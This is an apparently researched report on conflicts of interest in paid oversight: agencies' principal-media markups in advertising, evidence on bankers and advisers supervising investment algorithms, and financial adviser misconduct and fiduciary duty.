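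After the settlement, Digiday published buyers' ratings of how platforms handle fees and data. Buyers gave The Trade Desk 8.8 out of 10, Google's platform 6.5 and Amazon's 5.8. These ratings could mean that Publicis exaggerated the problem, or that buyers can't see the fees an auditor sees. If buyers can't see those fees, the lower-rated platforms might have worse problems that nobody has reported.

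In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed a similar conflict at Publicis when it accepted a proposed order allowing the company to buy LiveRamp, which advertisers, agencies and publishers use to match their customer data. The FTC was concerned that Publicis could disadvantage rival agencies' clients or use their confidential data to win their business. *Publicis faces five years of FTC oversight to close $2.2bn LiveRamp deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes the conditions. For five years Publicis must treat LiveRamp's customers equally and must not access their data, and it must pay for outside audits, which take place every six months for the first two years. LiveRamp must also write the rules into every customer's contract. These conditions protect LiveRamp's customers, but Publicis's own clients still depend on their contracts for protection when it recommends one ad-buying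 platform over another.

### How principal media works

The Trade Desk's chief executive responded to the audit by accusing agencies of demanding transparency while practising "principal-based buying", also called principal media. Ordinarily, an agency buys ad space from a publisher as the client's agent, passes on the cost and charges a fee. In principal media, the agency buys the space for itself, as the "principal", and resells it to the client at a price it sets.

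Suppose a publisher normally charges $10,000 for a block of advertising space. An agency that commits early and buys in bulk gets the block for $7,500 and offers it to the furniture company for $9,000. The owner sees a 10% discount. The agency keeps $1,500, which is a 20% markup on its cost and a margin of 16.7% on the selling price. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Markup*, both percentages describe the same $1,500, so a client who negotiates a limit should say which one it means.

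The owner also needs to know what the space would have cost in an ordinary purchase. Suppose the agency could have bought it as the company's agent for $8,000, without the full bulk discount. The result then depends on the agency's fee:

| How the agency buys | The client pays | The agency earns |
|---|---|---|
| As agent, with a 10% fee | $8,800 | $800 |
| As agent, with a 17% fee | $9,360 | $1,360 |
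| As principal | $9,000 | $1,500 |

Principal media saves the client $360 if the agency normally charges 17%, but costs the client $200 more if it normally charges 10%. The agency earns most as principal in both cases, so the client can't tell from its recommendation which case applies. An agency that has already paid for the space also has a reason to recommend it even when another website would reach more gardeners, because it loses $7,500 if nobody buys the space.

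Court documents show that GroupM, WPP's media-buying business, recorded more than $1 billion of "non-product related income" in 2023, which Digiday equates with revenue from principal media. Digiday's *The downstream implications of Publicis Groupe’s $2.2 billion bet on LiveRamp* also links Publicis to principal media, through businesses such as Epsilon.

### Why clients can't fully audit it

A client audits an ordinary purchase by comparing the publisher's invoice with the agency's bill. In a principal deal, the agency is the seller and keeps the publisher's invoice to itself. The furniture company's auditor can confirm that the company paid the agreed $9,000, but not that the agency paid the publisher $7,500.

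The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the main US trade body for advertisers, notes that the agency may even have paid nothing for the ad space it sells. A publisher can give an agency free space as a bonus for its clients' purchases, and the agency can then sell that space to the same clients. ANA's *The Continued Acceleration of Principal Media* (2026) advises advertisers to ask whether this has happened.

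Clients can usually still audit delivery, such as how many times an ad appeared and whether people could see it, which is useful but not always enough. One executive told the ANA that reports on where the ads ran came late or incomplete, and that some resold space was so poor that the company had to buy better placements elsewhere. At a technology company, the agency charged a single price for its services and the media. The company's fees fell, but its purchasing department could no longer tell whether the advertising itself was getting cheaper.

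Digiday points out that Publicis made much the same complaint about The Trade Desk's costs, and that agencies, too, cite confidentiality when advertisers ask about their margins on principal media.

### What advertisers say about it

The ANA surveyed its members in late 2025 and interviewed some of them through January 2026. Of 114 respondents, 58% said their companies had used principal media in the past year, up from 47% in its previous survey in early 2024. Another 12% didn't know whether their company used it, although the ANA had screened out people without a working knowledge of their company's media strategy. Most companies that used it spent less than 10% of their media budget on it, but 22% spent more than a quarter.

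The main worry was whether the agency's recommendation served the client's interest, which 90% rated as a challenge, compared with 79% in 2024. Loss of audit rights worried 77%. These answers measure distrust and don't show how often agencies gave bad advice. One company bought more principal media after its own statistical model showed that principal media performed better than the company's ordinary purchases.

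The sample is small and consists of ANA members who chose to answer. The 16 people interviewed also volunteered. Even if the ANA had drawn both samples at random, chance could produce a difference of up to about 12 points between groups this small, which is more than the rise from 47% to 58%. The rise in distrust is harder to explain by chance. Only 58% of respondents worked for companies that spend less than $200 million a year on US media, so the survey is weak evidence about businesses like the furniture company.

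The ANA also reports that the share of companies with guidelines for principal media fell from 62% to 57%, which it calls concerning. The World Federation of Advertisers concludes in *The rise of principal media* (2026) that companies' internal controls are weakening. That reading is doubtful because the new survey let people answer "don't know", which 17% did, while the old one offered only yes and no. The share answering "no" also fell, from 38% to 26%. Among those who answered yes or no, the share with guidelines rose from 62% to about 69%.

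### Ten years after the K2 report

Advertisers' distrust of agencies goes back further. After public allegations by Jon Mandel, a former media executive at WPP, the investigators K2 Intelligence reported to the ANA in 2016 that agencies were taking undisclosed rebates. A rebate is money or free space that a publisher returns to an agency, usually for buying a lot. If the furniture company pays $10,000 for space and the publisher then sends the agency $500, the real price was $9,500, and the agency has a reason to choose that publisher again.

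The ANA surveyed its members again in May 2026 for the tenth anniversary. MediaPost's *10 Years Later, ANA Finds Transparency Concerns Remain Acute* (2026) reports that the share worried about their media agency's transparency had fallen only slightly since 2014, and that members named principal media as the main reason for increased concern. Most had revised their agency contracts, 89% of them within the past two years, but only 54% had updated the contract to cover rebates and 61% to cover principal media. Many large advertisers had apparently not changed the relevant clause despite ten years of publicity.

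Rebates are still in dispute. *What Sony found when it stopped trusting WPP* (Oakes, 2026) describes court filings alleging that WPP kept 76% of the rebate money due to Sony in China. The allegations came partly from Sony's own audit. An advertiser as large as Sony can sometimes do its own auditing, but smaller ones need an agency or an outside auditor.

### The agencies' defence

Agencies argue that principal media gives clients lower prices, and many clients agree, with 76% in the ANA survey naming reduced cost as a benefit. The research firm Forrester says the agency also takes on most of the risk. If a client cuts its budget, the agency is left with the unsold space, and if prices jump before a holiday, the client still pays the agreed price. Forrester expected principal media to make up a third of all media billings in 2026.

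Clients also helped create the practice by pushing down fees. According to Forrester, advertising agencies have the second-lowest profit margins among nearly 30 sectors. An agency that can't earn enough from advice will look for money elsewhere, and some clients knowingly accept this. One consumer goods company, short of money for agency fees, let its agency keep an undisclosed margin on ad space the company would have bought anyway. The company treated the deal as a temporary fix that let it avoid cutting its campaigns.

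That is a reasonable trade for a client that understands it. But the ANA strongly cautions against using principal media mainly to save on fees, because the client still pays for the agency's services through the price of the space. The arrangement also weakens oversight, because an agency paid through markups is paid to sell space, and its client will find it harder to get impartial advice about which space to buy.

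### The clauses the ANA recommends

The ANA and the law firm Reed Smith have written a model contract whose section on "non-transparent services" covers principal media. The agency must get written approval from named senior people at the client for each purchase. Under the ANA's guidelines, a footnote in a media plan saying that principal media "may be included" does not count as approval. In its request, the agency must describe the ordinary purchases it considered, explain why this one is better, and list any rebates or audit rights the client would give up. The agency then reports its total sales of principal media to the client every month.

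Several clauses address the arguments that agencies make:

- The agency promises that it carries a material risk on the space. An agency that bought the $7,500 block only after the furniture company had committed to take it could not make that promise.
- The agency promises that the purchase costs no more than an ordinary one unless it discloses the difference and the client agrees. With a 10% fee in the example above, it would have to disclose the extra $200.
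- Principal media does not count towards the agency's performance targets. Otherwise an agency could win a client by guaranteeing low prices, then say that it can meet the guarantee only with its own space.

If the agency sells such space without approval, the client can refuse to pay, or it can treat the sale as an ordinary purchase, with full audit rights, and pay no more than the agency's own cost. In the example, the furniture company would pay at most $7,500. The ANA and its British counterpart, ISBA, also suggest capping the share of the budget that goes to principal media. Some advertisers also limit the agency's margin, but they would need to see its costs to enforce that limit.

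The promise about price has a similar weakness, because the agency itself supplies the comparison with an ordinary purchase. The ANA therefore recommends that the client's own media team, or an outside media auditor if the client has no such team, check the proposal against market prices. It also wants people from the finance, purchasing and legal departments to help set the policy. The furniture company has none of these departments. It could still ask for the clause on unapproved purchases, which gives the agency a reason to disclose the practice. Or it could choose an agency that agrees never to sell it space.

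## Bankers and advisers placed over investment algorithms

Advertisers can rarely tell how their campaigns would have done without an agency. The evidence from banking and investment is better controlled, because researchers have compared people who got only an algorithm's advice with people who also had a banker, and clients of more effective advisers with clients of less effective ones. But all of it concerns older algorithms, which predict loan defaults or keep a portfolio close to a target and don't plan their own steps as AI agents do.

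### How a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser chooses and rebalances investments by algorithm. Investors answer questions about their goals, finances and attitude to risk, and everyone placed in the same category gets the same investment strategy (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, 2026). Suppose the owner of the furniture company has $100,000 in savings, and the robo-adviser puts 60% into shares and 40% into bonds. If the shares rise by 20% and the bonds stay flat, shares make up about 64% of the portfolio, so the algorithm sells $4,800 of them to return to 60%. Some robo-advisers make this trade themselves, while others only recommend it. A hybrid service adds a human adviser, who explains the plan and helps with matters such as taxes and debt. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) puts the advice fee at one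 large hybrid service at 0.30% or less, which is at most $300 a year on $100,000.

### What bankers did to an AI's advice

The most direct test took place in 2021 at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) produced two kinds of advice on such loans, one from an AI alone and one in which a banker had the final say. They used real loans from a lending platform, so they knew which borrowers had later defaulted.

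The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans. It predicted default from seven facts about each loan, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation, and was right in 73% of test cases. It placed each loan in one of seven risk classes and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than from keeping the money.

For the second kind of advice, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts, chose a risk class and recommended for or against investing. Then they saw the AI's risk class and could revise both answers. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that bankers would not simply copy it. They paid the bankers for recommendations that turned out to be right.

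After seeing the AI's rating, the bankers moved towards it, but 30% of their final recommendations still differed from it. Their advice was on average three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but that difference could easily be chance. The reported p-value implies a 95% range from roughly an eight-point loss in accuracy to a two-point gain. The bankers probably didn't improve the advice much and may have made it somewhat worse.

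The bankers may still have caught some errors. Because the choice is whether or not to invest, each time a banker reverses the AI's recommendation, the banker either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If bankers reversed 30 of every 100 recommendations and accuracy fell by three percentage points, they corrected 13 or 14 mistakes and introduced 16 or 17. The formula in the first section counts every error an overseer catches but omits the good decisions they overrule.

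Some of these mistakes were bad luck, since a loan with a 15% risk of default can be a sensible investment and still fail. The bankers also had no information that the AI lacked. In the biology laboratory described earlier, people caught the agents' errors because they knew things about flies that were not in the output. A banker who knew that the borrower's employer was about to close might do better.

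### Why customers followed the banker

The researchers then gave the advice to customers visiting two of the bank's branches. For each of ten loans, customers received €100 to invest or keep, decided alone, saw the advice and decided again. A lottery chose which customers would be paid the real outcome of one of their decisions.

The researchers excluded seven people who gave the same answer throughout, leaving 130 customers in three randomly assigned groups. They told one group that its advice came from an AI, and another that its advice came from a banker who had worked with an AI. The third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker. For each loan, the banker's advice was the most common final answer among the bankers who had assessed it. This advice differed from the AI's recommendation on two of the ten loans. Each was right on seven, so the bankers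 had corrected one mistake and introduced another.

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time if they knew a banker was involved and 68% of the time if they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the rate at which customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones, though the 9-point increase could be due to chance.

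Customers followed advice from a banker who seemed to have worked alone at least as often as advice from a banker and an AI together. They might reasonably have thought that the two together would be more accurate than an AI alone, but if that were why they followed the joint advice, they should have followed the banker's own advice less often.

A second experiment, run online in 2024 with usable data from 87 participants, tested this more directly. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time, but the description of the adviser differed. Participants who read about a banker using AI still followed the advice 7 points more often than those who read about an AI. Before learning which adviser they had, participants guessed on average that a banker alone would be right less than 70% of the time, so they were not simply assuming that bankers predict well.

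Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker served largely as a peripheral cue, a feature that makes a message more persuasive without bearing on its content. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement increased self-reported emotional trust, which is roughly how comfortable someone feels relying on an adviser. People with more emotional trust followed the advice more often.

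The evidence that customers were not responding to better accuracy is stronger than the evidence for emotional trust. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remains unexplained. The questions about a more reasoned kind of trust gave inconsistent answers and could have missed it. People who still visit a bank branch may also like bankers more than most people do. The effect online was half as large, although that difference, too, could be due to chance.

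### When reassurance misleads

An overseer who catches errors improves the advice, while one who reassures people makes them more likely to follow it, whether it is good or bad. Reassurance helped the savings bank's customers because the advice was better than their own judgment.

Suppose that, as in the branches, a banker's presence leads customers to follow the advice in 15.5 more decisions out of 100. In those decisions they would otherwise have gone against it. If the advice is right 70% of the time, about 11 of the decisions change from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 6. If a is the share of advice that is right and d the number of extra decisions that follow it, then:

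net gain in right decisions = d(2a − 1)

Reassurance doesn't change the number of right decisions customers make when the advice is right half the time, but they make about three fewer right decisions in 100 when it is right 40% of the time. The formula assumes that reassurance works equally well for good and bad advice, which seems likely if the reassurance is unrelated to the content of the advice. It also counts decisions rather than money, although an investor loses more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan.

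Reassurance can help customers a lot when the advice is good. By the same arithmetic, a banker who raised the accuracy of the advice from 70% to 80%, but left customers following it 68% of the time, would add fewer than four right decisions in 100. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were about 45% higher when they knew a banker was involved. That estimate is based on the logarithms of payoffs, which give great weight to investments that lost nearly everything, so it doesn't mean that the average customer ended up with 45% more money. Yang and colleagues also warn that the added trust could harm customers when the AI is unreliable.

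In the online experiment, the description of a banker was enough to increase trust, since the advice was identical. A firm could therefore gain customers' trust by appearing to supervise its algorithm, without paying anyone to check it carefully. Customers would have no easy way to notice the difference.

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports that most of the AI tools in one study gave up long-term growth without much extra protection for the investor. A good adviser would notice that a portfolio was too cautious for a client who won't need the money for 30 years, but one who was merely reassuring could make the client comfortable with it, especially since a cautious portfolio seems safe. The adviser's fee also matters, because in that study a client paying the human adviser more than 1.03% a year would have ended up with less money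 than even the most cautious AI produced for free.

Vanguard's *What AI can—and can't—replace in financial advice* (2025) divides an adviser's work into analytics and empathy, and argues that AI will not replace the human adviser. Vanguard sells hybrid advice, so it has an interest in saying this. The distinction is still useful to clients, who can ask how much of their fee pays for each.

### Advisers at a large US service

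The best evidence on what human advisers add over several years comes from Vanguard's hybrid service, though the data are from 2014 to 2018 and cover older automation. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) studies the service, in which an algorithm built each client's plan and portfolio, and a human adviser explained the plan, stayed in touch and advised on related matters. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. One of the researchers works at Vanguard.

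The service had no comparable group of clients without human support, so the researchers compared advisers with each other. New clients got whichever adviser was free for a first call, and the service tried to spread the work evenly, so the assignment was close to random. The two groups of clients had similar wealth and past returns, but their average ages differed by about a year.

The researchers calculated the share of each adviser's clients who stayed with the service. They left out the client whose behaviour they were trying to explain, since otherwise a client who quit would lower the adviser's retention rate. They then split the advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups.

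| | High-retention advisers | Low-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Clients who quit per month, after a month of gains | just under 0.35% | 0.45% |
| Clients who quit per month, after a month of losses | just under 0.35% | 0.58% |
| Meeting time per client per year | 133 minutes | 115 minutes |
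| Client's time on the service's website per year | 401 minutes | 467 minutes |

The adviser made the most difference when the portfolio lost money, and meeting records suggest why. High-retention advisers arranged more meetings in ordinary times, so their clients may have known what to expect when markets fell. Low-retention advisers spent more time with clients during downturns, when it was apparently too late to persuade some of them to stay. Clients who left low-retention advisers were also more likely to say they disagreed with the investment method or wanted to manage their own money, while those who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost and performance.

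None of this came from better investments. The algorithm chose clients' portfolios, so which adviser a client had explained virtually none of the variation in them. The study therefore isolates the value of a human who doesn't correct the algorithm's portfolios.

To estimate that value, Greig and colleagues built a model in which clients learn from their returns and also get satisfaction from being enrolled. In the model, the extra satisfaction from a high-retention adviser is worth as much to a client as an extra 0.3% in annual return, which is about what the service charged. This satisfaction accounts for roughly 90% of the client's total benefit from having the better adviser, and greater confidence in the algorithm accounts for most of the rest. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and "satisfaction" includes anything clients value besides portfolio returns, such as help avoiding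 a tax bill or pleasant conversation.

The study does not estimate whether better advisers led clients to hand over a larger share of their money. Vanguard could not see what clients held at other companies, so the model treats each client as either fully in the service or out of it. A client who stayed enrolled but moved half their savings elsewhere would count as retained.

It is also unclear how much clients gained financially by staying. Advised clients earned about 0.2 percentage points more per month than clients who managed their own investments. But the service didn't assign clients to the two groups at random, and some self-directed clients held only cash. Few clients had negative average returns, so the data provide little evidence about a long downturn.

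Clients of high-retention advisers spent about an hour less per year on the service's website, which Greig and colleagues interpret as a sign of confidence. They may be right, and this confidence saves clients time if the algorithm is sound. But it would also make clients less likely to notice faults in the algorithm, which the advisers were not looking for either.

Small clients may not get even this kind of attention. Slides on Rossi's (2023) study, *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, show that the service gave a dedicated adviser only to clients with more than $500,000, while others shared a pool of advisers. With $100,000, the owner of the furniture company would have spoken to whichever adviser was available.

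### Investors who approve the trades themselves

Investors can also oversee a robo-adviser without any specialist. Milo Bianchi of the Toulouse School of Economics and Marie Brière studied a French service that recommends portfolios and alerts investors when their holdings drift from the target. Investors can accept, change or ignore the suggested trade. The data, from 2016 to 2021, cover more than 18,000 subscribers and 20,000 people who looked at the service but declined it.

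According to TSE's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), subscribers to a robo-adviser logged in more often, rebalanced more and earned higher returns. Bianchi and Brière then simulated the robo-adviser making every trade without asking, and performance was only marginally better. If leaving the decision with investors reduces performance so little, a specialist who merely approved the same trades for them would add very little.

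However, investors became significantly less likely to follow the alerts when share prices were falling. Rebalancing then usually means buying more of what has just lost money, which is hard to do. Vanguard's better advisers kept their clients enrolled in the same situation, so a specialist might help most when prices are falling. Because people chose whether to subscribe to the French service, its effect on returns is less certain than it would be in a randomized experiment. Comparing subscribers with people who had considered subscribing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

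Lambrecht and colleagues ran such an experiment, and human approval looked much more costly. Over ten weeks in 2022, 742 people in the UK each managed £50 in an artificial market, and 100 of them, chosen at random, received their final balance. One group had no help. Another received an algorithm's recommendation each week but had to make any trades themselves. For a third group, the algorithm made the trade unless the investor overruled it.

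The cash-like asset lost 10% of its value every week. By the last week, 39% of the unaided investors had put everything into it, compared with 25% of those given recommendations and 0.4% of those with automatic trades. The researchers calculated each portfolio's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum an investor would value as much as the risky portfolio. Automatic trading raised the certainty equivalent by almost £7.50 compared with no help, on a starting sum of £50. It also did significantly better than recommendations alone on most measures.

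The two studies differ partly because inaction was so expensive in the experiment. For a moderately cautious investor with £50, the algorithm would eventually hold £38 in cash and put £6 on each of two gambles that never won in the same week. If the first gamble won, the investor had £34.20 in cash, £16.80 on the first gamble and £0.60 on the second. An investor who then did nothing had a third of the money on the first gamble and almost no protection if the second won. An ordinary fund portfolio rarely moves that far even in a month, so a French saver who ignored an alert usually had time to reconsider.

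Investors kept watching even when trading was automatic. In the final week, 56% of the investors with automatic trades visited the platform, compared with 42% of those who received recommendations. Most of these visits were to check or confirm the algorithm's choice, but about a third were to change it.

By the experiment's measure, those changes could not improve the portfolio, because the algorithm always chose the one the researchers had calculated to be best for the investor's level of risk tolerance. But they had measured risk tolerance with a single choice among five lotteries, and some investors who overruled the algorithm may have known their own preferences better. In any case, an experiment whose algorithm is correct by design can measure the harm from human interference, but not the benefit of human oversight when the algorithm is wrong.

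### What changes when the algorithm acts all day

The savings-bank result is the most relevant to someone hiring a specialist to watch an AI agent, because it is the only one that shows whether experts improved an algorithm's decisions. They didn't, at least when they had the same information as the algorithm. That should lower expectations of a specialist who only approves or rejects what an agent proposes. The result applies less to a specialist who knows the client's business or configures the agent, since the bankers could do neither.

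The bankers also had a much easier job. They needed about ten minutes for ten loans. At that rate, checking the 300 actions a day by the furniture company's agent would take five hours, for a single client. Each loan was also a separate decision with its own €100, so a mistake on one had no effect on the next. But an agent's actions build on each other, so six stock orders might each look reasonable and together fill the warehouse with benches nobody will buy before spring.

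Vanguard's advisers spent around two hours a year with each client. That can be enough for a portfolio of index funds, which loses little if it is slightly off target for a few weeks. But if the furniture company's agent started ordering too much stock the day after a quarterly meeting, its adviser might not hear about it for three months. Vanguard's advisers also had no part in selecting investments, so their success doesn't show how quickly a person could recognise and stop a bad action.

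Their experience is more useful for deciding whether to keep an agent at all. Owners may abandon a good agent after one visible mistake, much as investors leave a sound portfolio after a bad month, and a specialist who explained the risks beforehand could prevent that. But sometimes the client should leave. An adviser who talked clients out of a failing algorithm would count as low-retention by Greig and colleagues' measure, and the company would lose the fees.

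## Financial advisers' conflicts of interest and the fiduciary duty

Regulators have dealt with conflicts of interest in financial advice for decades, and researchers have studied them through undercover visits, trading records and disciplinary files. Their evidence concerns human advisers and clients, mostly before 2016, and does not involve AI agents. But it shows what clients got from paid experts whose work they could not easily judge.

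Some advisers recommended whatever paid them best, some sincerely believed in poor investments, and some cheated. These problems need different remedies. Australia and the United Kingdom banned commissions in 2012 and 2013, which removes the reward for a biased recommendation. But a ban does not correct honest mistakes, and dishonest advisers can find other ways to take clients' money.

### Advice that follows the commission

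In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors, posing as clients, to financial advisers. Each auditor presented an existing portfolio. Some portfolios contained a mistake that is profitable for advisers, such as chasing returns (buying whatever has recently gone up). Others, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees, were bad for advisers' income.

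The advisers encouraged return-chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio of index funds. An impartial adviser would have discouraged the return-chasing and left the index funds alone. If the owner of the furniture company took $100,000 in funds that charge 0.1% a year to such an adviser and left with funds that charge 1.1%, the owner would pay an extra $1,000 a year to replace a portfolio that needed no change.

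Brokers who sell variable annuities face a similar temptation, because insurers typically pay them higher commissions on the more expensive ones. A variable annuity is a retirement product that invests the buyer's money in funds and can later pay it out as income. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, found that sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

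Neither study shows what the advisers were thinking. An adviser convinced that skilled managers beat the market would have given the auditors the same advice without a commission. One way to tell whether beliefs or commissions explain the advice is to look at how advisers invest their own money.

### Advisers who buy what they sell

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) uses trading records from two large Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who kept a personal portfolio at their own firm. These advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold and owed clients no fiduciary duty, so they had a financial incentive to sell clients expensive funds and buy cheap ones for themselves.

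Advisers paid slightly higher fund fees in their own portfolios than their clients did, an average of 2.43% a year compared with 2.36%. After costs, both groups earned about three percentage points a year less than passive investments with similar risk. On the average client's account of C$55,300, that is a loss of about C$1,700 a year.

The gap in performance stayed close to zero after the researchers adjusted for the commissions advisers get back when they buy funds for themselves. These rebates make an expensive fund cheaper for an adviser than for a client. Advisers are unlikely to have held bad funds just to persuade clients to buy them, because clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to reveal it, and advisers who left the industry went on investing in much the same way.

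These beliefs cost clients money. Clients of advisers whose own portfolios performed in the bottom tenth earned returns 1.6 percentage points lower than clients of advisers in the top tenth.

Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest elsewhere. They point out that the conflict may lie with the firm, which could hire advisers who sincerely favour expensive products. That doesn't explain their own results, because the two firms hardly screened advisers beyond checking their licences. But it could easily happen with AI agents if a vendor recruits its most enthusiastic users to install and supervise its product.

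The study also casts doubt on the value of asking experts whether they would buy the same thing, as clients naturally do. A specialist who runs the recommended agent in their own business is probably sincere, but may still be wrong about it. The client would learn more from a test with planted errors, as described in the first section.

### Cheats, and the firms that rehire them

Dishonesty is easier to measure in finance than in most trades because the records are public. FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers in the United States, publishes advisers' job histories, customer disputes and penalties in a database called BrokerCheck. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted six of the 23 types of entry as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, dismissals after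 allegations and concluded criminal cases. A settlement doesn't prove that anyone lied, so the count probably includes some honest errors. It also misses misconduct that clients never noticed.

About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and about 0.6% had new misconduct recorded in any one year. The median settlement was $40,000. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. They therefore account for roughly a third of new cases, so a client could avoid much of the risk by looking up an adviser's record.

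Employers often punished misconduct. About half of the offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, typically at lower pay. So roughly 70 out of 100 offenders were still working as advisers a year later. The firms that hired them tended to employ more offenders already and to be less likely to fire advisers for new offences. At Oppenheimer & Co., almost 20% of advisers had a record of misconduct, compared with less than 1% at Morgan Stanley & Co.

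Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in clients who don't know misconduct records exist. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with more retirees and fewer college graduates. This evidence is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to doubt that reputation alone will keep overseers of AI agents honest. The furniture company's owner can check a financial adviser on BrokerCheck in a few minutes. But an ad agency or consultant who configures AI agents doesn't have to register in a similar database, so the owner would have to rely on references the specialist chose.

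### Schwab's cash allocation

An honest, competent adviser who earns no commissions can still give advice that reflects the firm's conflict of interest. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of investment markets, charged three Charles Schwab subsidiaries over the company's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Schwab advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. But the algorithm kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank and lent out. The bank kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid to clients.

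Suppose, with invented numbers, that the furniture company's owner puts $100,000 into such a service and the algorithm holds $10,000 of it in cash. If the bank lends that cash at 3.5% and pays the owner 0.5%, it earns $300 a year, as much as it would from an open fee of 0.3% on the whole account. If the $10,000 would have earned 5% in other investments, the owner earns $450 a year less than they could have.

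According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from 2015 to 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. Its internal analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount really depended on "how much money the company wanted to make".

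The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million of this was repaid profit and interest, and $135 million was a penalty. They also had to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. According to Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), Schwab argued that investors could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting the firm hold some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide that it earned revenue. This arrangement can be fair, but only if clients know how much it costs them.

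A human adviser on Schwab's staff would have had little reason to object. The cash paid for a service that charged no advisory fee, so an adviser who urged clients to avoid it would have threatened the employer's income. Vanguard's hybrid service suggests that a typical staff adviser could not have changed the algorithm either.

An independent adviser could have done more, because the cash was visible in every client's account and could be compared with what other robo-advisers held. But no outsider could see the internal analyses. Clients who sued over the cash, alleging as much as $500 million in missed gains, had their case dismissed the week before the settlement, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*. The SEC could examine the company's records, but the settlement still came more than seven years after the misleading statements began.

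### What a fiduciary duty changes

The SEC brought its case under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which makes investment advisers fiduciaries. A fiduciary owes the client a duty of care, which means making a proper effort, and a duty of loyalty, which means not seeking private benefit at the client's expense. An adviser who breaches either duty can be liable for the client's losses.

Brokers have historically faced a weaker standard, because lawmakers saw them as merely carrying out customers' orders. In the mid-2010s, FINRA's rules required brokers to treat customers fairly and recommend suitable products. Suppose two annuities both suit a customer, but the worse one pays the broker a 7% commission and the better one 3%. Under that standard, the broker could recommend the worse annuity, while a fiduciary had to recommend the better one. Customers often couldn't tell which kind of adviser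 they had.

Some state courts, however, had ruled that brokers were fiduciaries too. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this difference between states to measure the duty's effects. They had data on every deferred annuity, a common retirement product, that one large company sold from 2013 to 2015. They compared brokers in neighbouring counties separated by a state border, where the duty applied on only one side.

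Customers on the two sides might differ for other reasons, so the researchers used a second group of advisers as a control. These advisers were registered as both brokers and investment advisers, and owed a fiduciary duty everywhere. For example, if returns on the side where brokers owed the duty were 0.40 percentage points higher for annuities that brokers sold and 0.15 points higher for those that the control group sold, the duty's effect would be the difference of 0.25 points.

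The actual estimate, adjusted for risk, was also 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 on $100,000. Brokers with a fiduciary duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed ones, which protect the buyer from market losses. The variable annuities they did sell offered more and better-rated funds. The duty also reduced the number of brokerage firms by 16%.

Opponents of the duty could explain those results without any improvement in advice. If compliance costs cause some firms to close, average quality will rise as long as the worst firms are the least profitable. Closures alone cannot add better products to the market, so Bhattacharya and colleagues checked whether brokers under the duty sold products of higher quality than any sold without it, and found evidence that they did. In their model, the duty both discourages poor advice and raises fixed costs. The fixed costs cause most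 of the closures, because a firm that faces only a penalty for bad advice usually profits more from improving its advice than from closing.

They also simulated stricter rules. Advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, although more firms left. Even raising only the firms' fixed costs did better than barring firms known to give poor advice, because barring them doesn't change how the others behave. These simulations depend on the model, and the data come from one company's annuities, but the comparison of neighbouring counties makes the main result fairly convincing.

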